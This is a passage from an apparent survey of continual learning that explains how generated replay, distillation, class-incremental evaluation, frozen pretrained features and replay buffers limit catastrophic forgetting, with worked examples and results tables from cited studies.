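to the loss, where θ* is the old weights. This is a quadratic penalty with xxᵀ as its curvature matrix. Distilling on (1, 0) protects θ₁, distilling on (0, 1) protects θ₂, and doing both reproduces EWC's diagonal penalty. Distilling on (1, 1) gives A's full matrix, including the off-diagonal entries that EWC throws away. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, derive the corresponding result for language models near their starting weights, where the penalty resists only changes that affect outputs on the chosen inputs. Unlike EWC's approximation, distillation also stays accurate on those inputs when the weights move far away, because it compares the actual outputs at every step.

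### Artificial inputs

Anthony Robins proposed in 1995 that the learner could make up its own inputs, a method he called pseudorehearsal. *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents with neural network function approximation* (2017) describes the simplest version, in which the learner sets each element of an input to 0 or 1 at random, runs the input through the old network, and saves the output as a target. The learner then mixes these input-target pairs into training on the new task. According to *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation* (2017), Robins found that pseudorehearsal with pure noise as inputs could almost completely eliminate interference.

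The two-weight example shows when the old model can stand in for the old data. Suppose the learner makes up the input (0, 1). The old model labels it 1, which the current weights already satisfy, so training on B still ends at (0, 1) and the loss on A is 0.5. If the learner makes up (1, 1) instead, the old model labels it 2. Training on this pair together with B's example gives (0, 2), which solves both tasks. The results differ because of the choice of input, since only (1, 1) covers what task A tested.

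There are only four possible inputs made of zeros and ones here, including A's. If the learner replays all four, each with the same weight as B's example, training ends at (0.6, 1.2), with losses of 0.02 on A and 0.18 on B. The model still performs almost as well on A, but replay also pulls it towards its old output of 1 on (1, 0), a side effect of training on A that B contradicts. Replaying random inputs helps preserve the old model's behaviour even where it isn't needed.

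Random pixel values in a 28 by 28 image almost never look like anything from the old task. Later work by Robins and McCallum on Hopfield networks, which store and recall patterns, pointed to this problem. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) reports that pseudorehearsal helped these networks most when the generated items were representative of the real ones.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, therefore trained a second network to produce the inputs. Their system pairs this generator with a "solver" that performs the tasks. The generator is a generative adversarial network, which learns to draw images while another network learns to tell its images from real ones. For each new task i, the system repeats four steps:

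1. The old generator draws images resembling those of all earlier tasks.
2. The old solver labels them.
3. A new solver trains on the labelled drawings mixed with the new task's real data.
4. A new generator trains on the drawings mixed with the new task's real images.

The new solver's loss is

r · E[L(S(x; θᵢ), y)] + (1 − r) · E[L(S(x′; θᵢ), S(x′; θᵢ₋₁))]

where S(x; θ) is the solver's output, L compares it with a target, x and y are real inputs and labels from the new task, x′ is a drawing, and r is the share given to the new task. The expression is joint training with drawings in place of old images and the old solver's outputs in place of old labels. If both were perfect, generated replay would match joint training.

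Shin and colleagues tested generated replay on handwritten digits, using the class-incremental version of Split MNIST. It did nearly as well as replaying the real old images with the old solver's labels. A solver without replay completely forgot earlier digits, and replaying random noise with recorded outputs didn't help. In a separate test, they trained a chain of solvers on the full set of digits. The first solver learned from real images, and each later one learned only from the generator and solver before it. Accuracy fell from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the fifth.

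The same study shows that better inputs can greatly improve distillation. When the researchers trained a model on photographed house numbers and then on handwritten digits, Learning without Forgetting lost accuracy on the house numbers. Distilling on generated house numbers prevented most of this loss. But on house numbers divided into tasks by digit, generated replay lost some accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the quality of the generator.

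### Recovering inputs from a classifier

A generator takes time to train and space to store. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) instead gets its images from the old classifier itself. Its method, DeepInversion, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, keeping the weights fixed, to find an image that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen old class. Many such images look like static, so the method also requires the new images to produce averages and variances similar to those that common image networks store for their inner layers.

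Inverting the two-weight model means searching for an input that makes it output 2, A's target. A search starting from (0, 0) raises both elements equally and ends at (1, 1), A's actual input, so replay can recover the joint solution. Starting from (1, −1), the search ends at (2, 0), which also gives an output of 2. Replaying that input leads to the weights (0.8, 1), with losses of 0.02 on A and 0.32 on B. A stored average input of (1, 1) would rule out (2, 0), but task A has only one example, so that average is the example itself.

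DeepInversion worked well on a few tasks whose images looked very different, but its developers found it no better than Learning without Forgetting when old and new classes came from the same dataset. *Always Be Dreaming* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) investigated why, using two tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. After training on the second task, the network's internal features for real images of the first task were closer to those for real images of the second than to those for the artificial images that stood in for the first. The network had learned to separate real images from artificial ones, because all its old-class examples were artificial and all its new-class examples were real. As a result, it tended to classify real images of old classes as new classes at test time.

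Their remedy trains the new task's features by comparing only new classes with each other, and preserves the features that mattered for old classes through distillation. Smith and colleagues report gains of up to 25.1 percentage points over DeepInversion, and better results than several methods that store real images. More realistic images alone don't solve the problem. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) generates images of old classes with Qwen-Image, a large general-purpose image generator, and finds that classifiers trained on the raw output still use the difference between real and artificial images as a shortcut.

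### Language models that write their own rehearsal text

A language model needs no separate generator, because it can generate text itself. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) created artificial examples of earlier tasks in three steps. First, they gave the original model two examples from an earlier task and had it write new ones in the same style. They used the original model because fine-tuning tends to damage the ability to imitate examples. Second, they had the latest version of the model rewrite the answers, since only that version had learned the tasks. Third, they sorted the results into 20 clusters and kept those near the centres, until they had a tenth as many artificial examples as the task had real ones.

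Researchers trained Llama-2-7b on five tasks in turn (answering questions, writing questions, judging sentiment, summarising and translating), with 2,000 training examples each. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with a reference text. Averaged over three task orders, the final score was 19.0 without rehearsal, 50.3 when rehearsing a random 10% of the real data, 52.2 when rehearsing examples the model had written itself, and 53.1 with joint training on all tasks at once. With ten tasks, the model's own examples scored 63.2, compared with 61.5 for 10% of the real data and 64.7 for joint training. On one of the five-task orders, EWC scored 15.9, slightly below the score with no protection against forgetting.

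Surprisingly, replaying artificial examples works better than replaying real ones. Huang and colleagues traced the advantage to the answers, because real questions replayed with the latest model's answers also worked better than the same questions with their real answers. Training the model on its own answers only teaches it to stay the same, while real answers can pull it towards wording it would never produce.

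Two later studies also used the old model to reduce forgetting. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) had the model write text without any prompt, and found that mixing this text into fine-tuning worked better than replaying the original training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a hardware description language. Because Llama's training data is undisclosed, they replayed another model's public data instead. Training the model to predict this text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Training it to match the old model's next-word probabilities (distillation) almost eliminated forgetting, both on this text and on text the old model had written.

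Marek and colleagues also trained a model with 2 million weights on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000, in that order. Without replay, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When, before each new task, the model generated examples of the earlier ones to replay, it forgot nothing. However, replay can't increase a model's capacity. Even with replay, a model with 6 million weights that had trained on 17,000 words or word fragments per weight could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English.

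The best evidence on the choice of inputs comes from Shi and colleagues, who fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 questions with short answers about either energy and engineering or biomedical research. The models learned the facts but began to answer everything briefly. A typical response to a general instruction shrank from 190 words to 20, and accuracy fell on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding. The researchers then compared several kinds of replay, none of which much changed how many new facts the models learned.

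| What the models replayed | Change in instruction-following accuracy | Average loss on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 points | 28.1 points |
| Old outputs on the new domain's answers | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the old model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| General instructions with answers from a public dataset | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| The same instructions with the old model's own answers | −2.6 | 2.4 |

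The second row is essentially Learning without Forgetting, and it fails for the same reason as distilling on (1, 0). It covered only a tenth as much text as the last row, which may explain part of the difference, but the unprompted text matched the last row in length and still protected much less. That weaker protection also casts some doubt on how completely unprompted text protected Llama, where Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests. Such tests can miss most of this kind of damage, since scores on the one Shi and colleagues used fell by only 0.4 points without any replay.

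The general instructions in the last row covered much the same areas as the tests: instruction following, academic subjects, mathematics, code and translation. It is untested whether replay also preserves abilities missing from the prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests or handling very long documents. Someone who doesn't know what a model learned can't be sure that the prompts cover all of it.

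Model developers use text generated by the old model even when they have real data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose later-stage training data are public. Jupiter-N's training mix includes some of those data along with text generated by the unmodified Nemotron model. When such data are missing, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) first has the model reconstruct a general set of instructions. In a related approach, on-policy self-distillation, the model generates the outputs while it is still training.

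### Copies of copies

A generator trained on new images can forget how to generate old ones. The standard solution, used in the fourth step of deep generative replay, is to train it on its own generated images as well. It therefore learns the first task from copies of the original images, then from copies of those copies, and so on.

*Trajectory Replay* (Palma, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share λ of the training data comes from the old generator, the best possible new generator draws from the old distribution with probability λ and from the new one otherwise. If λ stays at ½, the first task's share halves with every update and is below 0.1% after ten. To keep all tasks equally common, the learner has to raise λ to k/(k + 1) when it adds a task to k earlier ones.

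Their method also reduces copying errors in flow models, which turn random noise into an image through many small movements. Ordinary replay runs this process to the end, so the errors in each movement add up. Palma and colleagues instead train the new model to match the old one's movements at randomly chosen points along the way. This halves the computation needed on average, and it gave better results than ordinary replay and distillation on image generation. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a similar principle to diffusion models, which remove noise step by step, and combines distillation of every step with a form of EWC.

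Rare cases can vanish even if every generator copies its training data without error. Suppose that one image in 1,000 shows a rare disease, and that each generator trains on 1,000 images sampled from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. There is a 37% chance that the first sample contains no images of the disease. The chance that the disease has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten, and once it is gone it can't return. Larger samples slow the loss, but real generators also make errors.

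Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, trained generators on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then retrained them round after round on their own output. By a standard measure, some generators' pictures eventually differed from the real flowers as much as CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles do. The labels deteriorated faster than the pictures. Within a few rounds, a classifier trained on the generated flowers did little better than chance on real ones.

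This is much worse than the loss of 0.25 points over five solvers on handwritten digits. Digits are easier to draw, and there are only ten of them. The flower generators also had to draw a requested kind of flower, so when one drew the wrong kind, the picture got the wrong label. In deep generative replay, the old solver labels each finished picture, which the flower experiment doesn't test. But an old solver can also be wrong, and *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) describes how a poorly learned task leads to poor drawings, which harm every later stage.

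Theoretical results leave open how serious the problem is. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) studies generators that must eventually produce only valid new examples, even though their own output may be mixed into the data they learn from. This mixing makes an otherwise achievable goal impossible for some uncountable collections of possible languages, but never for countable ones.

Several designs limit the damage. Huang and colleagues generate examples of each task once and store them, so later models never regenerate them from generated text, though the stored text grows with every task. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) has a robot model generate episodes of its earlier tasks from written instructions and filters out the inconsistent ones. The model succeeded in 94.0% of trials, compared with 68.0% for a version that started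 each episode from a real stored observation. That version also had no filter, so the result shows only that real observations didn't make up for the absence of the rest of the method.

One advantage of generated replay over a small buffer is that a generator of fixed size can produce any number of different pictures, whereas the buffer repeats the few it has. This variety helps only if the generated pictures still resemble the old data. In *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025), which concerns detecting fake faces, generated pictures were more varied than the same number of stored ones.

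### The letter and the purpose of the assumption

Learning without Forgetting and classifier inversion keep only the old network, so they satisfy the hidden-data assumption if no old example can be recovered from it. Banning inversion wouldn't reduce what could be recovered from the network. A separate generator adds another risk because it may memorise sensitive data, as Smith and colleagues point out.

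Some methods labelled "data-free" or "without real data" still keep old data or something computed from it. *Class Impression for Data-free Incremental Learning* (Ayromlou et al., 2022) starts the inversion of a medical image classifier from the average image of each class. The aim is to produce typical images of the class without reconstructing any patient's scan, though a class average protects patients only if the class is large. Self-synthesized rehearsal, in its main form, keeps 1% of each task's real data, or 20 examples, to show the model what to imitate. Replacing these with other examples of the same task lowered the five-task score only from 52.6 to 52.5 on the task order tested, so the method can work without stored data if someone knows enough about the old task to write new examples.

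Some methods get replacement data from outside, such as images of the old classes generated by Qwen-Image or instructions from a public collection. These methods carry no old examples forward, so they are acceptable to a hospital that must keep its scans private. They are a problem for a researcher testing whether a learning rule retains knowledge, because Qwen-Image can generate bicycles for a classifier that has completely forgotten them, and training on those images teaches the class again.

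## Telling apart old and new classes never seen together

A classifier can fail on old classes without having forgotten anything about them. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) give the example of a model that learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses. Even if the model still tells cats from dogs perfectly after the second task, it may never have learned to tell cats from cows, because the cat data was no longer available when it trained on cows.

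Suppose a classifier learns cats and dogs in its first task, then cows and horses in its second. It gives each class a score and picks the highest. Adding 10 to the cat and dog scores on every image changes neither the choice between cat and dog nor a loss computed over those two classes alone, but the classifier will now label many cows as cats. Each task's data alone therefore don't determine the overall level of that task's scores. To set the two levels relative to each other, the learner needs images from both tasks or a substitute for them.

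### Separate outputs and a shared output

In task-incremental learning, a network usually has a separate output layer for each task. At test time, it is told which task an input belongs to and compares scores only within that task's layer, so it doesn't matter if one task's scores are generally higher than another's. In class-incremental learning, the network compares the scores of all classes, old and new, in one shared output layer.

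Ordinary training on a shared output raises the scores of new classes relative to those of old ones. Suppose a network learned cat and dog in the first task and is now learning cow and horse. Given an image of a cow, it assigns each of the four classes a probability of 25%. With the usual classification loss, the gradient pushes the score for cow up with a strength of 0.75 and each of the other three down with a strength of 0.25. Horse images push the score for horse back up, but no image in the second task does that for cat or dog, so the network soon labels nearly everything a cow or a horse.

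Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that the tests then in common use hid this weakness. They proposed five requirements for a fair test:

- Later inputs resemble earlier ones enough that the model sometimes confidently mistakes them for old classes.
- All tasks share the same outputs.
- The model gets no task label at test time.
- The learner can't freely retrain on old tasks.
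- There are more than two tasks.

Permuted MNIST, on which EWC first did well, fails the first requirement because digits with newly shuffled pixels don't resemble anything the network has seen. Split MNIST with separate outputs fails the second and third requirements. Split MNIST with one shared output meets all five, and on this version a network trained with EWC could classify only the most recent pair of digits. Variational continual learning, which uses an approximate posterior from each task as the prior for the next, had the same problem. Storing 40 examples per task improved its results, but the gain seemed to come entirely from those examples. A form of generated replay was nearly perfect.

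In another test, Farquhar and Gal trained the networks in the same way, with a shared output, but at test time allowed only the two digits of the correct task as answers. All the methods then did well. The networks that seemed to have lost 0 and 1 completely could still tell them apart, so much of what had looked like forgetting in the shared-output test was confusion between tasks.

### The same methods in three settings

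Four years later, van de Ven and colleagues measured how much the setting matters by running the same methods on task-, domain- and class-incremental versions of the same data. They used Split MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, which they divided into ten tasks of ten classes each. For CIFAR-100, they pretrained the network's early layers on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes, and then froze them.

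| Method | Digits, task-incremental | Digits, domain-incremental | Digits, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2% | 66.9% | 21.2% | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
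| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Deep generative replay | 99.5% | 95.6% | 90.4% | 71.4% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

When given the task label, EWC scored within a percentage point of joint training on the digits. Without the label, in the class-incremental setting, it scored 20.6%, about what a model would score if it recognised only the last two digits. Distillation did no better on the digits in this setting, though it helped somewhat on CIFAR-100. Replaying generated images worked well on digits but badly on photographs. Only replaying real images worked reasonably well throughout.

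The high task-incremental scores are also less impressive than they look. On CIFAR-100, ten small separate networks, which can't forget, scored 76.8% with the same total number of weights as the single network the other methods used. EWC, synaptic intelligence and both forms of replay did no better.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that importance penalties fail in the class-incremental setting because they preserve old distinctions but provide no way to compare classes from different tasks. Replay makes that comparison possible during training. The alternative is to keep a separate description of each class and compare the descriptions at test time. To do this, they trained one small generative model per class and assigned each image to the class whose model fitted it best. This method scored 93.8% on the digits and 46.8% on CIFAR-100. It beat replay of stored images on both, and was only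 3 points below joint training on CIFAR-100.

An early version of this work, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), concluded that only replay gave acceptable results when the model had to infer the task. That was true of methods at the time but no longer holds. Li and colleagues reran 19 methods in 2025, and several that stored no images and used a large pretrained network reached 83% to 92% accuracy on ten-task CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues found that even EWC does well when it starts from a large pretrained network.

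### Choosing the task and choosing within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, separate the two abilities that class-incremental learning demands. If each class belongs to exactly one task, then

P(cat) = P(cat | first task) × P(first task)

Suppose a model is shown an image of a cat, a class from the first task. It assigns a 40% probability to the image belonging to the first task and 60% to the second. Within the first task, it gives "cat" a probability of 95%, and within the second, it gives "cow" 90%. Multiplying these gives 38% for "cat" and 54% for "cow", so the model answers "cow". Task-incremental learning tests only how well the model chooses a class within a given task.

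With the usual loss, −log P, the product becomes a sum, so the class-incremental loss is the loss from choosing the class within the task plus the loss from choosing the task. Kim and colleagues conclude that good performance on both parts is necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental performance, whether or not the method explicitly identifies the task.

They also connect choosing the task to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. Each task gets a detector that estimates how likely an image is to belong to it, and the learner divides each estimate by their sum to get that task's share. If every detector gives 0.9 to images from its own task and 0.1 to all others, the correct task's share is 90% with two tasks but only 50% with ten, because the nine wrong detectors' estimates also add up to 0.9. Detectors that work well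 for a few tasks may therefore be too weak for a long sequence.

The researchers combined detectors with methods that keep separate weights for each task, such as Hard Attention to the Task, and beat strong baselines by a large margin. Their theory describes a finished model, but not how to train it. A detector for cats and dogs has to learn while those images are available, and it must reject cows without having seen one. If its features don't capture what distinguishes cats from cows, it can't tell them apart even if it forgets nothing.

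### What data teach when they arrive together

A model might miss useful features even when every task contains all the classes. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) propose that a learner with perfect stability and perfect plasticity would still do worse than joint training, because some features turn out to be useful only when data from several tasks are considered together. They call this benefit of joint training co-observation.

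Their simplest experiment has two tasks. A network first learns to tell odd from even digits in clean images, then small from large digits in noisy ones. The test is to tell odd from even digits in noisy images, which combines the first task's labels with the second task's noise. Features learned by training on both tasks together did better than the combined features of networks saved after each task, even though the saved networks had forgotten nothing.

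The main experiments remove the difference between tasks altogether. The researchers shuffled a set of images and divided it into four random chunks with the same distribution, so no classes were new and nothing drifted. They then compared four learners:

- The sequential learner trains on one chunk after another.
- The ensemble does the same but saves a copy of the network after each chunk and uses the features of all the copies.
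- The incremental joint learner continues training at each stage on all the data so far.
- The offline joint learner trains once, from scratch, on everything.

To compare only the features, they froze each network at the end of training and fit a linear classifier on top, using all the data. They did this on CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes. In two cases the networks learned without labels, with Barlow Twins and I-JEPA.

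| Data and training method | Sequential | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.6% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.3% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.3% | 71.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.8% | 59.8% | 62.6% | 69.4% |

The ensemble can't forget, so its lead over the sequential learner measures forgetting. Incremental joint training does better still, which Hess and colleagues attribute to co-observation. They attribute the difference between the two joint learners to loss of plasticity, since one of them has to keep training the same network. On CIFAR-100 these three gaps are 5.8, 3.9 and 0.9 points. With I-JEPA they are 6.0, 2.8 and 6.7, so the gap attributed to loss of plasticity is the largest there.

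The researchers checked two other explanations. The ensemble has four times as many features as a single network, but reducing them to the single network's number changed the ensemble's final accuracy by at most one point. The ensemble's copies also come from a network that was forgetting as it trained, which might have made that network a worse learner, but taking the copies from networks trained with distillation made little or no difference.

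The results don't show exactly why the separate learner does worse. In the last stage on CIFAR-100, it goes through 12,500 images about 100 times, while the incremental joint learner goes through 50,000 images about 25 times. The separate learner may miss features that span several chunks, or it may overfit to its smaller set of images. Either way, a learner that never forgot anything would still do worse than the joint learner.

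On ImageNet-100 with labels, the distillation method Learning without Forgetting reached 79.9%, close to the ensemble but well short of incremental joint training, as this account predicts. Replay of 12,500 stored images from each earlier chunk reached 81.3%, slightly above the result for perfect retention. Hess and colleagues take this as a sign that replay restores some co-observation as well as preventing forgetting. With I-JEPA, however, replay beat the ensemble by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.

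All of these networks started from random weights. A frozen pretrained network learns no new features during the sequence, so separating the data can't make its features worse.

### Comparing classes through stored averages

The most successful exemplar-free methods use this fact. They pass every image through a frozen pretrained network and keep only the average features for each class and a covariance matrix, which records how features vary, individually and together, within classes. Adaptive Continual Memory, described earlier, also used frozen features but stored them for every image.

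If all the classes share one covariance matrix Σ and are equally common, an image with features z gets the score

w_cᵀz + b_c, with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀw_c

for class c, where μ_c is the class average. This is linear discriminant analysis, and *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) gives it in this form. For a small example, let the network turn each image into two features. Within every class the first has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and they vary independently. A new image has features (5, 2).

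| Class | Task | Stored average | w | b | Score for (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 2) | −2.5 | 4 |
| Dog | 1 | (2, 6) | (0.5, 6) | −18.5 | −4 |
| Cow | 2 | (6, 4) | (1.5, 4) | −12.5 | 3 |
| Horse | 2 | (6, 8) | (1.5, 8) | −36.5 | −13 |

The learner classifies the image as a cat, with a probability of 73% against 27% for cow. The image is closer to the cow average in plain distance, at 2.2 against 3.0 for the cat average. But the first feature varies so much within classes that the image's difference of 3 from the cat average is only 1.5 standard deviations, whereas the image is 2 standard deviations from the cow average on the second feature. The learner can compare cats with cows this way even though it never held images of both at the same time.

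The statistics are sums, much like the table G for linear regression, so the learner can add new statistics to the old ones. If it updates Σ this way, it ends with the same classifier as a learner that had all the images from the start. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) uses a simpler version that keeps Σ fixed and updates a running average for each class. Each average depends only on its own class, so learning a new class doesn't change the averages for the old ones.

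*TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach, using CLIP as the frozen network. CLIP was trained to match images with text and describes each image by 512 features. For each class, the method stores the number of images, their average features, and the covariance, a table of variation around that average. A class with 100 images varies in at most 99 of the 512 directions, so its own covariance is a poor estimate. The method therefore mixes 10% of the class's own covariance with 90% of one pooled from all classes. On ImageNet-R in ten tasks, this raised final accuracy from 71.2% to 81.3%. Combining the result with CLIP's own match between the image and the class name raised it to 82.9%, and adjusting the wording of the text for each class added another 0.2 points.

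For 100 classes, the averages and one shared matrix would take about 0.7 megabytes at 32 bits per number. With a separate matrix for each class, the total would be about 53 megabytes.

The results also show that task boundaries hardly affect such methods. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that stores only class averages on nine datasets, once with ten equal tasks and once with half the classes in the first task. Its final accuracy was the same under both splits on eight datasets and differed by 0.03 points on the ninth. Their full method also outperformed three replay methods that kept 20 real images per class. It reached 81.7% on 397 kinds of scene, compared with 77.1% for the best of the three, and 64.6% on aircraft models, compared with 63.4%. They tested only one class order, so small differences like the one on aircraft could easily change with another.

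### Learned prompts

Other methods freeze the pretrained network and learn a small extra input for it, called a prompt. These networks are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each small patch. The prompt is a set of extra vectors, learned by gradient descent and added to the sequence, that changes how the network processes the image.

Learning to Prompt (L2P) keeps a pool of prompts, each with a key. For a new image, it selects the prompts whose keys best match the frozen network's features for that image. DualPrompt has one set of prompts for all tasks and a separate set for each task. CODA-Prompt blends its prompts with weights that depend on the image. Selecting or blending prompts partly identifies the task, since images from different tasks tend to get different prompts.

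Li and colleagues reran all three on ten-task CIFAR-100 and got final accuracies of 82.9%, 83.2% and 85.3%. RanPAC reached 91.8%. It passes frozen features through a fixed random layer and fits a linear classifier from accumulated sums, as in the regression example with G and b. Li and colleagues suspect that prompt methods may owe their success more to the pretrained network than to the prompts. RanPAC's higher accuracy supports this, because it learns no prompts during the sequence.

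### How much comes from pretraining

If the pretrained network can already recognise most of the classes, a high score says little about continual learning. CLIP offers a direct check, because it can classify images from the class names alone, before any training on the tasks. These are the final accuracies after ten tasks in the tests by Wang and colleagues:

| Dataset | CLIP with class names only | Class averages only | Full method |
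|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.3% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 67.8% | 85.8% | 98.5% |
| ObjectNet | 26.4% | 40.1% | 49.2% |
| Aircraft | 18.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |

On food, CLIP started with nearly all of the final accuracy. On aircraft, it could rarely match a picture to the name of the aircraft model, but its features separated the aircraft models well enough that using the stored statistics more than tripled its accuracy. The objection is therefore strong for some benchmarks and weak for others. The per-class generative models on handwritten digits also show that comparing classes at test time can work without pretraining.

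Fixed features limit how accurate any classifier trained on them can be. The low scores on ObjectNet and aircraft could mean that CLIP's features suit those images poorly or that the classes are hard to tell apart. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the results with joint training of the whole network, and Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Accuracy can also depend on how classes are grouped into tasks. Li and colleagues combined five datasets of digits, letters, clothes and photographs. When each task was one dataset, RanPAC reached 87.1% and DualPrompt 73.5%. When the classes were shuffled, so that one task might contain the digit 7, dogs and aeroplanes, these scores fell to 58.0% and 52.8%, while iCaRL, which replays stored images, stayed at about 82%. Li and colleagues attribute DualPrompt's drop to the difficulty of finding one task prompt for unrelated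 classes. RanPAC's drop more likely comes from a change in the first task, because RanPAC as originally published tunes the network on that task before freezing it. They attribute it instead to RanPAC's random layer, but that layer is fixed and gives an image the same features whichever task the image belongs to.

Freezing the network too early is riskiest when no suitable pretrained network exists and the learner has to train its own on the first task. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) notes that methods that freeze the network after the first task, such as FeTrIL and FeCAM, have trouble learning new knowledge when that task is small. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs is unlikely to have learned features for horns or hooves.

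If the network keeps learning, however, the stored averages no longer describe the features it produces. In the example, suppose training on later tasks moves a typical cat's features from (2, 2) to (7, 2). With the old averages, that cat scores 5 for cat and 6 for cow. As *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) points out, the learner can't recompute the averages exactly without the old images. *Geometry-Anchored Transport Framework for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) estimates them instead. It learns a map from old features to new ones by passing the current images through both versions of the network. It then draws artificial feature vectors from each old class's stored statistics, sends them through the map, and computes a new average and covariance. The map can be wrong for old classes that look very different from the current images, a weakness it shares with Learning without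 Forgetting.

All of these methods also need classes to average over. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues warn in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) that researchers develop and compare many methods only on sequences of new classes, so their conclusions may not carry over to other problems. One example is recognising facial expressions from 12 muscle regions, each active or inactive, which gives 4,096 classes if every combination is a class. With 32 regions there would be 4.3 billion classes, and almost none would have any images to average.

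## How results change as more past data are kept

Many of these difficulties ease when the learner is allowed to keep a few real images. It can then recompute class averages after the network changes, test itself on old tasks, and train on cats and cows together. Experiments that vary the number of stored images therefore measure how much accuracy the learner loses when it cannot keep past data.

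### Filling the buffer and mixing the batches

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, describe a simple form of replay for a learner that reads each new example once. At every step, the learner does the following:

1. It takes ten examples from the current task.
2. It draws ten examples at random from the buffer.
3. It takes one gradient step on all 20 together.
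4. It decides which of the new examples to store.

For the last step, the learner can use reservoir sampling, which works without knowing how long the stream will be. If the buffer has room for m examples, the first m go straight in. Once the learner has seen n examples, the next one enters with probability m/(n + 1) and replaces a randomly chosen entry, so each existing entry survives with probability n/(n + 1). An earlier example that was in the buffer with probability m/n is now there with probability

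(m/n) × n/(n + 1) = m/(n + 1)

which is the same as for the newcomer. The buffer is therefore always a uniform random sample of everything so far. With 500 places and a stream of 50,000 images, each image has a 1% chance of being in the buffer at the end. The learner reuses the stored images heavily. According to *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020), it replays an early image about 5,000 times when it draws 32 per step from a buffer of this size.

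A uniform sample can miss whole classes when the buffer is tiny. If a buffer has 85 places for 85 equally common classes, each class has a 37% chance of having no images in it, so about 31 classes would be missing. A ring buffer avoids this by reserving the same number of places for each class and keeping the latest examples in them.

### Stored examples as constraints

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, thought that training directly on a small buffer would obviously overfit to it. As described earlier, their method (GEM) instead alters any step that would raise the loss on stored examples. Let g be the gradient on the new example and gₖ the gradient on the stored examples of old task k. If g · gₖ is negative for any old task, GEM replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies

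g̃ · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

Finding g̃ is a quadratic program, which the learner can solve with one variable per old task instead of one per weight.

In the two-weight example, the weights start task B at (1, 1), where the loss on A is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the first step violates no constraint. With a step size of 0.1, that step moves the weights to (0.9, 1), and the output on A falls to 1.9. After that, B's gradient conflicts with A's, and GEM removes the conflicting part. θ₂ then rises as fast as θ₁ falls, and training ends at (0, 1.9) with a loss of 0.005 on A. Replaying A's example would reach (0, 2), because replay also minimizes the old loss, while GEM only prevents it from rising.

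### One image per class

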